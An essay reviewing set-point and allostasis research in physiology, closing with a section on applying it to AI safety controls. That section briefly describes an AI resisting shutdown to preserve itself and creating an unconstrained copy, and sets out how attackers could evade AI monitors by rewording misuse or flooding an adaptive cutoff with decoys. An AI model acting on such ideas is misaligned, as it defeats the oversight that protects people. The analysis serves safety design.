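Bar and colleagues estimated the diet line, one of the two curves in their model, from data that Harris and colleagues published in 1986. Harris and colleagues fed rats 40%, 100% or 160% of normal intake through a tube for 20 days. Appetite had no influence on intake during this period, so the rats' fat at the end gives the diet line. Bar and colleagues fitted a straight line, on which rats fed 160% had about twice as much fat as untreated rats, and rats fed 40% had about 13% as much.

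The rats then ate freely. The underfed rats overate at first and the overfed rats ate less than normal, and both groups moved back towards normal over the following days. Each day provided one value for the rat's current fat and one for how much it chose to eat. These pairs trace the appetite line, which falls as fat rises. The fitted curve never goes above about 1.4 times normal intake, however thin the rats were.

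The falling appetite line rules out the purely passive lake model for these rats, because in that model how much an animal chooses to eat doesn't depend on its fat. The appetite line is compatible with both Wirtshafter and Davis's settling point and a set point. The diet line is less certain, since it rests on only three feeding levels and on the assumption that the rats' fat had stopped changing after 20 days.

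A treatment has moved the diet line if fat and eating change in opposite directions, and the appetite line if they change in the same direction. An overactive thyroid and a cold room both reduce fat and increase eating, so they move the diet line. Gastric bypass and filling dietary fibre reduce both fat and eating, and a more varied diet increases both, so all three move the appetite line.

Bar and colleagues checked the rule against 90 interventions from 67 publications. The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in the cases they report, but their predictions about timing did not always hold. In three experiments with running wheels, for example, rats ate less at first, whereas the model predicts a steady increase.

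Some treatments change both appetite and energy use. Oestrogen given to rats without ovaries reduces their fat, but their eating dips only at first and then returns almost to its old level. Bar and colleagues explain this as a weaker appetite combined with higher energy use, and separate experiments have found both effects. A researcher who recorded only the rats' final food intake could have concluded that oestrogen had no effect on appetite.

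### Two limits instead of one target

The dual intervention point model, the band design from physiology, could explain the Pima data. Speakman and colleagues suggest that starvation set the lower limit during evolution and that predators set the upper one, because fat animals are easier to catch. Once early humans had weapons and fire, predators mattered much less, and random mutations could shift the upper limit. People today would then have similar lower limits but very different upper ones. Almost everyone would stay fairly thin when food is scarce, but gain weight up to their own upper limit when it is plentiful.

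In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) tested the evolutionary part of this argument with a simulated animal that chooses between foraging and resting to minimise its risk of death. The best strategy had a single threshold when switching between the two was safe, and two thresholds when switching carried its own risk from predators. The two thresholds weren't independent, because lower predation raised both by a similar amount. That would make the thinnest animals heavier too, and wouldn't produce the long tail of very heavy people seen in human populations.

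In their simulation, too little fat reduced survival much more than too much did. This suggests another reason for weak control of weight gain, since there would have been little selection pressure for a strong upper limit.

Nobody has yet tested the two-limit model properly in humans. Ravussin said in a statement from his research centre, Pennington Biomedical (2026), that biologists still don't fully understand how the body regulates weight, and he called for rigorous tests. He and his co-authors propose comparing healthy people who are naturally very thin with people who have obesity. Both groups would fast, perhaps for 24 to 48 hours, and then eat freely. If weight has a set point, both groups should respond similarly. If it has two limits, the thin group should respond faster or more strongly, because they are already close to their lower limit.

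In a 2024 experiment, people could eat whatever they wanted from vending machines with 40 items. They ate as much after a day of normal eating as after a day of fasting, probably because the food was so appealing that it masked any difference in hunger. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues therefore recommend bland food for such tests.

Nobody knows whether the body regulates fat, lean tissue, stored carbohydrate or something else. A thin person loses proportionally more lean tissue than a heavy person who loses the same weight, so equal weight loss may not be an equal disturbance. If the thin group responded more strongly, it could be because they were closer to a limit or because they had lost more of whatever the body regulates.

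Existing data give the two-limit model mixed support. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity, as the model predicts. Overfeeding experiments in the United States and Britain in the 1980s and 1990s found similar weight gains in lean and heavy people, but in an Edinburgh study published in 1963, lean people gained less. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that by the 1980s plentiful food had already brought everyone close to their upper limit, whereas in 1950s Edinburgh only lean people were near theirs. They call this explanation speculative. If researchers can fit either result to the model by assuming a different food environment, neither result tests the model until someone measures that environment independently.

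The main objection to the two-limit model is that many people with obesity struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, although they should be far above their lower limit. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues reply that some of these people's hunger may come from knowing that they are on a diet. The canagliflozin trial weakens that reply, because its patients ate more even though they didn't directly notice the calorie deficit. The two-limit model explains this only if the patients happened to be near their lower limits.

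### Weight regain after GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs have let researchers study the return to an old weight in thousands of people. The best trials give everyone the drug for some months and then randomly switch some participants to a placebo. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano et al., 2026) identifies two such trials as having a low risk of bias. In one, people who stopped semaglutide gained 6.9% over 48 weeks, while those who continued lost another 7.9%. In the other, people who stopped tirzepatide gained 14.0% over a year, while those who continued lost another 5.5%. Because participants were assigned at random, these trials show that stopping the drug caused the regain.

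The newest pooled estimate comes from *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults* (2026), which combined six studies with 8,993 patients. Patients gained an average of 9.1% after stopping the drugs, though the certainty of the evidence was low.

Two other reviews differ on how much weight people eventually regain. Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. They estimate that people regain 60% of the lost weight within a year and eventually level off at about 75%. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, fitted a straight line and project that people who stop semaglutide or tirzepatide return to their starting weight after about a year and a half.

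The reviews mostly agree about the period for which there are data. For the newer drugs, West and colleagues report a loss of 14.7 kg and a regain of 9.9 kg in the first year, about 67% of the loss. But the 75% plateau and the complete return are both extrapolations, because only one of West and colleagues' 37 studies followed people for more than a year, and the six trials behind Budini and colleagues' curve stopped at a year.

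Better data on the final weight wouldn't settle whether the body has a target weight, because a complete return to the starting weight would fit both a set point and a settling point. If regain does stop at 75%, the target may have moved, or people may have kept some of their new habits.

The speed of regain is more informative. People regain weight more slowly than the canagliflozin result would suggest. With an appetite gain of 95 kcal a day per kilogram lost, someone 15 kg below their old weight would eat about 1,400 kcal a day more than they did before treatment. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) puts the energy content of fat tissue at 9,400 kcal per kilogram. Even if all the regained weight were fat, Hall's formula predicts that people would be halfway to their final weight in about eight weeks, compared with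 23 weeks in Budini and colleagues' curve.

Some of the difference may arise because the drugs take time to clear, or because people try to limit what they eat after stopping. The gain measured during a steady loss of glucose may also not apply after people stop taking a drug. Measuring hunger and eating would help distinguish these explanations, but Marchetti and colleagues found that withdrawal studies have generally not tested what drives the regain.

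Such measurements still couldn't distinguish a proportional controller with a target from a settling point with equally strong feedback, just as no record could distinguish the pumped lake from the lake with the wide outlet. Müller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't directly assess a set point in humans. Even energy balance is hard to measure. In one carefully controlled feeding study, two standard methods of calculating it differed by 800 to 1,000 kcal a day, about as much as appetite would rise after a loss of 8 to 10 kg.

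## Clinical and long-term evidence on set points that move

Nobody has found a set point for body weight, so researchers can't observe it moving. Temperature, blood pressure and breathing are easier to study because physiologists know where the main sensors are and can follow what happens when a sensor's working range shifts. Some of these shifts save lives, and others do damage over years. A fairly direct way to tell them apart is to push the variable back towards its usual value and count how many patients survive.

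### Fever

Kluger's *Is Fever Beneficial?* defines a fever as a rise in body temperature caused by a raised set point. This excludes overheating in a sauna and heat stroke, in which the body's cooling has failed. *Let fever do its job* (Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues, 2020) points out that people feel cold and may shiver while a fever is rising, then feel too warm and may sweat when it breaks. The same person can therefore shiver at 38 °C in the morning and sweat at 38 °C in the evening. A set point fixed at 37 °C could not explain the shivering, because the body would already be above it.

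Fever starts when immune cells detect an infection and release a protein that acts on the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates temperature. This raises the body's target temperature, and the body then warms itself however it can. Lizards make little heat of their own, so they move to warmer places. The desert iguana, *Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, stays close to 38.5 °C if it can walk between hot and cool areas, according to *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (1974). After an injection of bacteria, it stays about 2 °C warmer. Since the iguana reaches this temperature by choosing a warmer spot, its fever can't be waste heat from an active immune system.

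Experimenters can also set a lizard's body temperature from outside. In *Fever and survival* (1975), Kluger and colleagues infected iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. Survival was significantly higher at the warmer temperatures. According to *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?*, all the lizards at 34 °C died, while infected lizards could survive at 42 °C. A temperature of 38 °C is close to a healthy lizard's target but was too cool for an infected one.

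*Fever* (1976) reports a second experiment, in which twelve infected lizards received the same dose of sodium salicylate, a relative of aspirin that lowers fever. Five still warmed by at least 0.6 °C, and they survived the week. The seven that didn't warm that much died within three days. If fever were unrelated to survival, the chance that the five feverish lizards would be exactly the five survivors would be about 1 in 792. But the experimenters didn't control which lizards developed fevers, so those five may have been healthier to begin with. The 1975 experiment is better evidence because the experimenters chose the temperatures.

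Mammals show a similar effect. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?* describes an experiment on mice with abdominal infections. All the mice at a normal 37.5 °C died, but half of those at 39.7 °C survived.

Kluger estimates that each extra degree of fever raises metabolic rate by 10% or more, and argues that evolution would be unlikely to keep such a demanding response across so many species if it did no good. Giacometti, Servino and colleagues (2026) pooled 47 studies of reptiles and amphibians in *When cold-bloods heat up* and found that fever was common but varied considerably. It was strongest in species from habitats with variable temperatures, where a feverish temperature may fall within the animal's normal daily range. That fits the idea that animals raise their target temperature further where doing so is less of a strain. Kluger's evolutionary argument is about averages,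 though, and he accepts that a fever can harm someone with a weak heart.

### What happens when doctors lower a fever

The largest of the drug trials described here is *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection* (2015), also known as HEAT. Researchers randomly assigned 700 feverish intensive-care patients to a placebo or to a gram of intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol) every six hours. By day 90, 15.9% of the acetaminophen group and 16.6% of the placebo group had died. In the first four weeks, the acetaminophen group had a median of 23 days alive and out of intensive care, compared with 22 for the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

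The HEAT trial is too weak to show that fever doesn't matter in people. Its margin of error runs from a third fewer deaths on acetaminophen to 39% more, or a death rate between about 11% and 23%. Acetaminophen also doesn't cool people much. *Fever in Sepsis Revisited* cites a study of 59 critically ill patients in which temperature changed by 0.86 °C with the drug and 0.56 °C without it, so the drug accounted for perhaps 0.3 °C. HEAT's patients also had antibiotics and intensive care, which the iguanas did not.

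Stronger cooling looks worse. Wrotek and colleagues describe two trials that cooled patients below normal temperature, one in meningitis and one in septic shock. The investigators stopped both early because more of the cooled patients were dying. These trials went well beyond removing a fever, so they are stronger evidence that forcing temperature below normal is dangerous than that a high temperature is useful.

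*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled four trials with 1,236 patients and estimated 43 more deaths per 1,000 patients when doctors treated the fever, with a range from 48 fewer to 174 more. On that basis, the guideline weakly recommends against treating fever in sepsis.

Observational studies have far more patients, but differences between those patients can confound the results. Wrotek and colleagues cite a study of 269,078 intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand, in which lower temperatures were associated with more deaths among those with infections. But the frailest patients may be the ones who can't raise their temperature. *Rinaldo Bellomo's seminal contribution to observational research using the ANZICS CORE registry* describes how, in the same study, moderate fever was associated with better outcomes in infected patients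 and worse outcomes in uninfected ones. This is consistent with a raised target helping only when there is an infection to fight, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

A cleaner test would keep one group feverish and hold the other at normal temperature. *Management of spontaneous septic hypothermia in intensive care* describes a randomised trial, SEPSISCOOL 2, that makes this comparison in ventilated patients with septic shock.

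The animal evidence, at least, is good enough to say that a moving set point can save lives. It matters what moves the set point. In a fever, infection raises it, and the body detects infection separately from temperature, so a lizard stuck in a cold spot doesn't lower its target temperature. Once the infection is over, the signal fades and the target comes back down.

### Blood pressure

Baroreceptors are nerve endings in the walls of two large arteries, the carotid in the neck and the aorta. When blood pressure rises, the artery walls stretch and the baroreceptors fire faster. The brainstem responds by slowing the heart and relaxing the blood vessels.

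This reflex also resets in a useful way. Pressure rises during exercise and stays up, and the reflex keeps working around the higher pressure. Until about 1980, physiologists generally thought that exercise overrode the reflex or switched it off, according to *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors*. Schwartz and Stewart (2012), in *The Arterial Baroreflex Resets with Orthostasis*, explain that the S-shaped curve relating pressure to heart rate shifts but keeps its shape. The reflex therefore still protects a runner from sudden drops and spikes. *Cardiovascular Reflexes* adds that the gain is unchanged and that the signals behind the shift come from the brain's motor cortex and the working muscles. As in a fever, information from elsewhere moves the range.

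In chronic hypertension, the high pressure itself shifts the pressure range in which the baroreceptors respond. *Baroceptor Function in Chronic Renal Hypertension* (McCubbin, Green and Page, 1956) showed this with recordings from the carotid sinus nerves of hypertensive dogs, whose receptors had shifted to a higher range. A pressure that would have caused strong firing in a normal dog's nerve caused much less in the hypertensive dogs.

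*Silent Effects of High Salt* describes how a very salty diet changes the body's control of blood pressure. Salt increases blood volume, which raises the pressure. At first the baroreceptors fire more, and the reflex counteracts the rise. If the pressure stays high, the baroreceptors become less responsive because of changes in the surrounding artery wall and in their nerve activity. The kidneys also adjust their release of salt and water to the higher pressure. The brain then receives a normal signal even though the pressure is high. If a drug lowers the pressure quickly, the reflex responds as if it were dangerously low and speeds up the heart.

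*Cardiovascular Reflexes* reports that the reflex usefully counters a change in pressure for a few hours to a few days, so the warning is brief. The reflex's target drifts, as in the lake example, but it adapts much faster.

This doesn't mean that resetting causes hypertension. *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* reports that cutting the baroreceptor nerves in animals makes blood pressure vary much more, but raises its average for only a few days. The American physiologist Arthur Guyton took such results to mean that the baroreceptors only smooth out short-term changes and the kidneys determine the long-term level. In his view, resetting removes an obstacle to high blood pressure, but something else must raise the pressure.

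Guyton may have overstated his case. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* points out that pressure could return to normal after the nerves are cut because another mechanism compensates, in which case the recovery would reveal little about what the intact reflex does. In the study's rats, which had hypertension of kidney origin, the reflex kept opposing the rise in pressure over the long term. So the reflex probably resets only partly and keeps some of its original protective effect.

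The baroreflex can shift its range without weakening, as a runner's does. Hypertension also shifts the range, but *Angiotensin II and the Cardiac Parasympathetic Nervous System in Hypertension* reports that it weakens the reflex too, and that among patients with hypertension, those with a less sensitive reflex are more likely to die.

Bringing raised blood pressure back down clearly helps. SPRINT, a large American trial published in 2015, assigned 9,361 people with raised blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease to a systolic target of below 140 or below 120 mmHg. The trial stopped early, after about three years, when 4.5% of the higher-target group and 3.3% of the lower-target group had died. The patients' own reflexes had come to maintain a higher pressure, and patients did better when a doctor imposed a lower, fixed target.

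### Carbon dioxide

People with severe lung disease often can't breathe out enough carbon dioxide, and it builds up in their blood. The body's main carbon dioxide sensors, on the surface of the brainstem, respond to acidity. Carbon dioxide forms an acid when it dissolves, so measuring acidity is nearly as good as measuring the gas at first, but it becomes less reliable over time because the body can neutralise the acid without removing the gas.

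The standard equation for blood shows how:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × CO₂ pressure))

With a normal bicarbonate of 24 mmol per litre and a normal CO₂ pressure of 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If CO₂ rises to 60 mmHg, bicarbonate rises only slightly at first, to perhaps 26, so the pH drops to 7.26, and a healthy brain would respond with a powerful urge to breathe. Over the next several days, the kidneys retain bicarbonate. When it reaches 32 mmol per litre, the pH is back to 7.35, although CO₂ is still 60. The fluid around the brain changes similarly, and most of the urge to breathe disappears.

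A patient can also get considerably worse before feeling it, because the same rise in CO₂ lowers pH less when CO₂ is already high. pH depends on the ratio of bicarbonate to CO₂, so with bicarbonate held steady, a rise in CO₂ from 60 to 70 mmHg lowers pH by 0.07, while a rise from 40 to 50 mmHg lowers it by 0.10.

Separate sensors in the neck still respond to low oxygen, so too much oxygen can weaken such a patient's drive to breathe. Medical students have long learned that this can stop the patient breathing, but it is at best a partial explanation of the danger. When researchers gave patients pure oxygen, breathing dipped and then mostly recovered, yet carbon dioxide kept rising, largely because the oxygen increased blood flow to badly ventilated parts of the lung. In an Australian trial, Austin and colleagues (2010) had ambulance crews give 405 patients with suspected chronic lung disease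 either high-flow oxygen or just enough to keep their blood oxygen saturation between 88% and 92%. In the high-flow group 9% died, compared with 4% in the other group. Healthy people usually have a saturation above 95%, so the safer range was below normal.

Lowering the carbon dioxide itself can help if doctors do it slowly. Köhnlein and colleagues (2014) assigned 195 stable patients to ordinary care, either alone or with a home breathing machine set to lower their CO₂ substantially. After a year, 33% of the patients given ordinary care alone had died, compared with 12% of those who also had the machine. A Dutch trial that started home ventilation soon after a respiratory crisis found no such benefit, so timing seems to matter. The adaptation seems to make a bad situation bearable by protecting the body from acid, but it doesn't fix the underlying failure.

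### Predicting instead of correcting

Peter Sterling, who coined "allostasis" with Joseph Eyer, thinks physiologists put too much weight on error correction, which can act only after something has gone wrong. In *Allostasis: A Model of Predictive Regulation* (2012), he argues that the brain does better by predicting what the body will need. For example, insulin starts to rise when a person tastes food, before the sugar reaches the blood. Prediction also lets organs share resources. If the brain can send extra blood to the muscles before a sprint and to the gut after a meal, neither needs its own permanent reserve.

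The lake example illustrates how useful prediction can be. With rain at 120, the proportional pump with a gain of 4 left the water at 104. If the operator had used a forecast to set the pump to remove an extra 20 units a day from the moment the rain increased, the lake would have stayed at exactly 100. But if the forecast is wrong and the rain stays at 100, the same setting lowers the lake to 96. Both errors are 4, so whether acting on the forecast is better depends on how often it is right.

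Sterling applies this to hypertension. When a person lives for years in circumstances that demand vigilance, the brain keeps predicting a need for high blood pressure, and the arteries and kidneys adapt to it, so on his account nothing has malfunctioned. He distrusts drugs that block one mechanism, because he expects the brain to compensate through others, and would rather reduce the demands on the person. SPRINT weakens the case for this approach to treatment, because drugs that held pressure down saved lives. However, it didn't compare the drugs with a less stressful life, which would be much harder to randomise.

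Khan tested movable set points in simulation. Six artificial animals searched for food in worlds where the supply was constant, changed gradually, or switched abruptly between four items and one. Some had a fixed target for energy. In others, a stress signal lowered the target when food was scarce or the animal was far from its targets. Averaged over the three worlds, the animals with movable targets lived about 13% longer. A version whose stress threshold also depended on friendly contact with others lived about 29% longer than the fixed design. The gap was widest in the harshest world and small where food was constant.

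Length of life is a fair measure, but Khan's other measure, the distance between each animal's internal state and its own set point, is less convincing because an animal that lowers its set point when hungry will score better without eating. The simulation also imposes no penalty for adjusting, as Khan acknowledges, so it can't show whether a body that adjusts constantly would wear out sooner.

### The cost of adjusting

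The neuroscientist Bruce McEwen and the psychologist Eliot Stellar introduced the term "allostatic load" in 1993 for this accumulated wear. Stress hormones help a person through an emergency, partly by raising blood pressure and blood sugar. McEwen argued that the same responses do damage if they come too often, don't weaken as the source of stress becomes familiar, or don't switch off afterwards. He also described a case in which one system responds too weakly and others overreact to compensate.

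Teresa Seeman and colleagues measured allostatic load using ten markers, including blood pressure, waist-to-hip ratio, cholesterol, long-term blood sugar and several stress hormones. A person scored a point for each marker on which they fell in the riskiest quarter of the sample. Many later studies use some version of this count.

High allostatic load scores are associated with earlier death. *Allostatic Load and Mortality*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Parker and colleagues, found a 22% higher death rate among people with high load than among people with low load (confidence interval 14% to 30%). If 10% of people with low load died over some period, about 12% of people with high load would. The death rate from cardiovascular disease was 31% higher.

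That is a modest effect, and its cause is hard to know. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar each predict death, so a score made from them would too, even if McEwen were wrong about accumulated wear. An undiagnosed illness may also raise someone's score. Poverty and smoking can raise the score and shorten life by separate routes, and statistical adjustment corrects only for factors that researchers have measured well. Many studies also measure the markers only once, which can show that a person's blood pressure is high that day but not how it got there, which is what the theory is about.

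If the cutoffs are quartiles of the sample itself, about a quarter of people will be past the cutoff on each marker, and the average score on ten markers will be about 2.5 whether the population is healthy or sick. Researchers can use such a score to rank people within a study, but not to detect that a whole population is getting worse. Cutoffs based on clinical limits avoid this problem, but studies that use different limits are harder to combine.

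### Addiction

In *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001), George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended the idea to pleasure. A drug lifts a person's mood, and the brain reacts with an opposing process that brings mood down to a little below where it started. Given enough time, the opposing process fades. If the person takes another dose before then, their mood starts slightly lower, and a new opposing reaction adds to what remains of the last. Over weeks or months, the reward circuits become less active between doses and the brain's stress signalling becomes more active. Eventually the person takes the drug to feel normal but doesn't quite manage to. Because each dose is only a little less satisfying than the one before, the person gradually loses the contrast with how they used to feel, which would have warned them.

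The best evidence that set points move comes from rats. Ahmed and Koob (1998) let some rats take cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. The one-hour rats took a steady amount, while the six-hour rats took more and more. Ahmed, Koob and colleagues (2002) later measured the weakest electrical current to a reward area of the brain that rats would work for. This threshold rose in the six-hour rats as their intake escalated, which suggests that ordinary rewards were losing their effect. Because the experimenters decided which rats had long access, that access probably caused both changes. It's less clear whether the rising threshold caused the escalation.

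Koob and Le Moal use the term "set point" for the level that moves, but "settling point" might be better, because their mechanism is a balance between two opposing processes and doesn't require the brain to hold a target for mood. Their account also has difficulty explaining why people relapse years after withdrawal has ended. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that drugs make the brain's wanting more sensitive even as liking stays the same or falls, which explains late relapse more easily. The two accounts are compatible, and both processes could well occur in the same person.

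### Does allostasis add anything?

Some physiologists think coining the word "allostasis" was a mistake. Roger Carpenter argued in *Homeostasis: A Plea for a Unified Approach* (2004) that control theory had long included everything allostasis was supposed to add, since a controller can take its target from a higher controller and can act on a forecast. If homeostasis always allowed for changing set points, allostasis is mainly a second name for the same thing. Trevor Day made a related complaint about stress research in 2005, when he thought allostasis didn't help define stress.

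These critics of allostasis are right about the mechanism. The exercising runner's reflex is an ordinary feedback loop with a range shifted by another part of the brain, and the earlier equations for the lake also describe it. Defenders of allostasis could answer that many textbooks did teach fixed set points and that doctors did try to return every reading to normal, but that is a reason to teach homeostasis properly. Besides fever, Wrotek and colleagues list other cases from intensive care in which trying to restore normal readings failed to help, or less treatment did as well or better, including extra oxygen for heart attacks and aggressive feeding.

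The term "allostasis" also covers things that have little in common. People have used it for a fever, a runner's blood pressure, a hypertensive patient's baroreceptors and a cocaine user's mood, and the label doesn't help a doctor decide which to treat. Sterling's claim about prediction is more useful because experiments can test it. If the body is predicting rather than only correcting errors, its response should begin before the variable has moved, as insulin release does at the first taste of food.

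## Arguments for and against carrying physiology over to AI

An argument by analogy applies a finding from one system to another because the two have a similar structure. The argument's strength depends on what produced the finding. The lake with the drifting target lost its protection because of a simple equation, so any monitor that follows the same equation will lose its protection too. A finding that depends on artery walls or kidneys may not carry over at all.

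### Proposals modelled on living things

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues that many AI objectives should work like hunger or body temperature, where too much is harmful as well as too little. The AI would have several objectives, each with an optimal zone, and would lose reward for straying from any of them:

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of objective i. Suppose there are two objectives, each with a weight of 1 and a target of 10. An agent that reaches 10 on both scores 0, one that reaches 12 and 8 scores −8, and one that reaches 20 and 0 scores −200. An agent that maximised the sum of the two amounts would rate all three equally. Squaring penalises large deviations heavily, so Pihlakas's agent has a reason to work on whatever is furthest from its target, and it can stop when everything is close enough. Pihlakas also expects the agent to be easier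 to interrupt, because each objective matters less.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found that language models on long runs sometimes pushed one objective without limit, even when the task gave a target they shouldn't exceed. So models of that time didn't reliably handle bounded objectives, but the result doesn't show whether training on such objectives would make a model safer.

Critics object that an agent with modest goals could create another agent whose goals are not modest. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips and is too lazy to guard them obsessively. It could make a copy of itself without the laziness and have the copy guard them. Pihlakas replies that homeostatic goals are necessary but not sufficient, and that the copy's side effects would count against the original agent's other objectives. This reply works only if those objectives cover the side effects that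 matter.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, are more concerned with agents that lose track of a task over hundreds of steps. They propose two feedback loops. A fast inner loop keeps the agent on its goal, for instance by repeating the original instructions every 20 to 50 steps. A slow outer loop revises the goal or asks a human when the inner loop isn't working, such as when the same requirement is still broken at several checkpoints in a row. They warn that combining the two jobs makes an agent either too rigid or prone to drift.

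The two-loop design comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who called it ultrastability. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) starts from "essential variables", which an animal must keep within limits to survive. Ordinary feedback deals with routine disturbances. A second feedback loop changes the system's own parameters. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces a later definition, in which this second loop acts "when and only when these variables pass outside given limits".

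Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate this. It had four pivoted magnets that pushed on one another through electrical connections. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from its centre, a switch replaced some of the connection strengths with new random values, and it kept doing so until the magnets stayed near their centres. Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot wired backwards. The autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. The homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but it would then try other settings until one levelled the plane.

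Ashby's system changes its parameters but keeps its limits fixed. Wang and colleagues describe an outer loop that can change the limits themselves, which is riskier. If the loop relaxes a limit whenever the system keeps breaking it, the limit drifts like the lake's target, only with a delay. Asking a human would guard against this, but Wang and colleagues list it as only one of the outer loop's options.

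In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes that good behaviour should come from incentives. Chai compares current training methods to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police have to supervise every transaction. Chai's alternative is an AI made of five modules that compete for computing resources. A module that helps fabricate an answer causes problems for the others and later receives fewer resources, so a module keeps more resources by working honestly.

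This is a settling-point design, because no part of the system has a set target for honesty. Chai still keeps some things fixed, including a possible minimum of 5% of resources for each module. People also choose the modules, set the initial strength of their interactions and watch for drift. For example, they would need to intervene if the module that enforces rules dropped to almost no resources. Chai accepts that the competition could settle somewhere stable but useless, with every module producing bland answers because they take few resources to produce. The framework also can't determine which values to build in.

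### Goals inside the system and settings around it

Pihlakas, Wang and colleagues, and Chai write mostly about what happens inside an AI system. KL coefficients, refusal thresholds and monitor cutoffs are settings that people apply to the model or its training from outside, and they have no goals of their own. Even if bounded goals make an agent less grasping, that is no reason to prefer an adjustable cutoff to a fixed one.

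Both subjects are relevant to one of the open problems that Wang and colleagues list, which is how an agent could learn from its operators when to stop and ask for approval. If busy operators approve nearly everything, the agent may learn to ask less often even though its actions are no safer than before.

Ashby's separation of fixed limits from movable parameters is more useful for safety settings. A team could regularly plant test attacks in the traffic and change its monitor's cutoff only if the monitor caught fewer than, say, 90% of them. That limit would stay fixed, and the team wouldn't change the cutoff because of complaints, long review queues or the number of alarms.

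Ashby's account suggests two precautions. First, the limit has to trigger a response before serious harm occurs. In his example, the body releases adrenaline when blood sugar falls below about 0.07%, before the tissues begin to starve at about 0.06%. Second, each setting needs enough time to show whether it works, so the homeostat waited two or three seconds between trials. If the team planted only ten attacks a day, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks on average would fall below the 90% limit about one day in twelve by chance.

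The homeostat's random search is a poor model for a safety team. In Ashby's hypothetical system, a random setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a suitable one takes a second on average. Each additional environment the setting must also suit multiplies the time by ten, so finding one that suits eight environments would take nearly four months.

Pihlakas's point about excess also carries over to AI. An AI with no limit on its caution might spend all its resources checking that it had done no harm, so Pihlakas wants safety measures to also have a point at which they are sufficient. A refusal threshold that blocks every harmful request by blocking nearly everything has the same fault.

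### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection shaped the body's set points over an enormous number of deaths. Ashby's theory assumes that a species inherits its essential variables and that evolution has put the triggers in roughly the right places. A developer, however, may choose a safety threshold from a few thousand labelled cases. A bodily set point therefore deserves some trust because it has lasted, but a new threshold has no such record to support it.

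One reply is that natural selection favours reproduction in past environments, so it may do little about high blood pressure in old age. Another is that developers can test thousands of cutoffs overnight without killing anyone. But those tests depend on labels that may be wrong or incomplete, while selection acts on real survival. Even in simulation, Khan could compare designs by how long the animals lived, but developers scoring a cutoff cannot count harm that nobody noticed.

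This objection is strong against the claim that AI controls should have moving targets because bodies do, but much weaker against using physiology as a warning. If evolved controls can settle at harmful levels, developers have no reason to assume that newer ones won't.

Another difference is that people try to get misuse past an AI monitor, whereas nobody tries to fool a patient's blood pressure sensors. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) offers a partial reply from immune systems, while accepting that such analogies have inherent limits. Immune systems evolved alongside infectious agents, some of which actively undermine them, and they combine built-in defences with ones that adapt to new threats. Ashby notes that a stalking cat keeps its prey's surroundings looking peaceful until the last moment, and that an animal that spits out bitter strychnine has no defence against a tasteless poison.

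Bodies face deception, but mostly in systems other than those that regulate weight, temperature and blood pressure, so experiments on those three variables are poor evidence about how a control performs when someone is trying to defeat it.

Ashby's arithmetic shows how far an opponent could shift the range a system holds by interfering with its sensor. Suppose a system keeps its sensor reading between 0 and 10, and the sensor reports 5a − 20, where a is the real quantity. The system then holds a between 4 and 6. If someone alters the sensor so that it reports 5a + 5, the system holds a between −1 and 1, even though its limits haven't changed. Similarly, if users learn to word their misuse so that it scores two points lower, a cutoff of 7 works like a cutoff of 9.

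An adaptive rule gives attackers another way to keep cases from reaching reviewers. Suppose a rule holds a monitor to 100 alarms a day, and an attacker sends 60 harmless requests that look extremely suspicious. The rule raises the cutoff until 60 of the usual 100 cases no longer reach a reviewer. With a fixed cutoff, the reviewers would get 160 alarms. They might not have time to check every alarm, but they would know that something had changed.

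Bodies and AI developers also face different pressures. A body that regulates itself badly may die, while a developer that loosens a threshold may gain revenue and receive fewer complaints, with the harm falling on other people. Chai would change the costs until safe behaviour costs least. But the people who set those costs have their own interests, and Chai compares them to legislators who write loopholes into the tax code.

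*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a different approach, a 2019 proposal by Man and Damasio to give machines a form of vulnerability and self-preservation by having them keep a "virtual body" within a viable range. This wouldn't change the developer's incentives, and it could make the machine harder to control. Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to tolerate interruption, but an agent that regulates its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off. The effect on control depends largely on which variables the designers choose to regulate.

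Neither reply overcomes the objection. If a threshold settles wherever the pressures on a developer balance, it will reflect harm to outsiders only to the extent that outsiders can put pressure on the developer.

Finally, a developer can restore an old cutoff in minutes, whereas nobody can return a body to the state it was in a year ago. This advantage has limits. The developer has to notice the problem first, the old cutoff may no longer suit current traffic, and restoring it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

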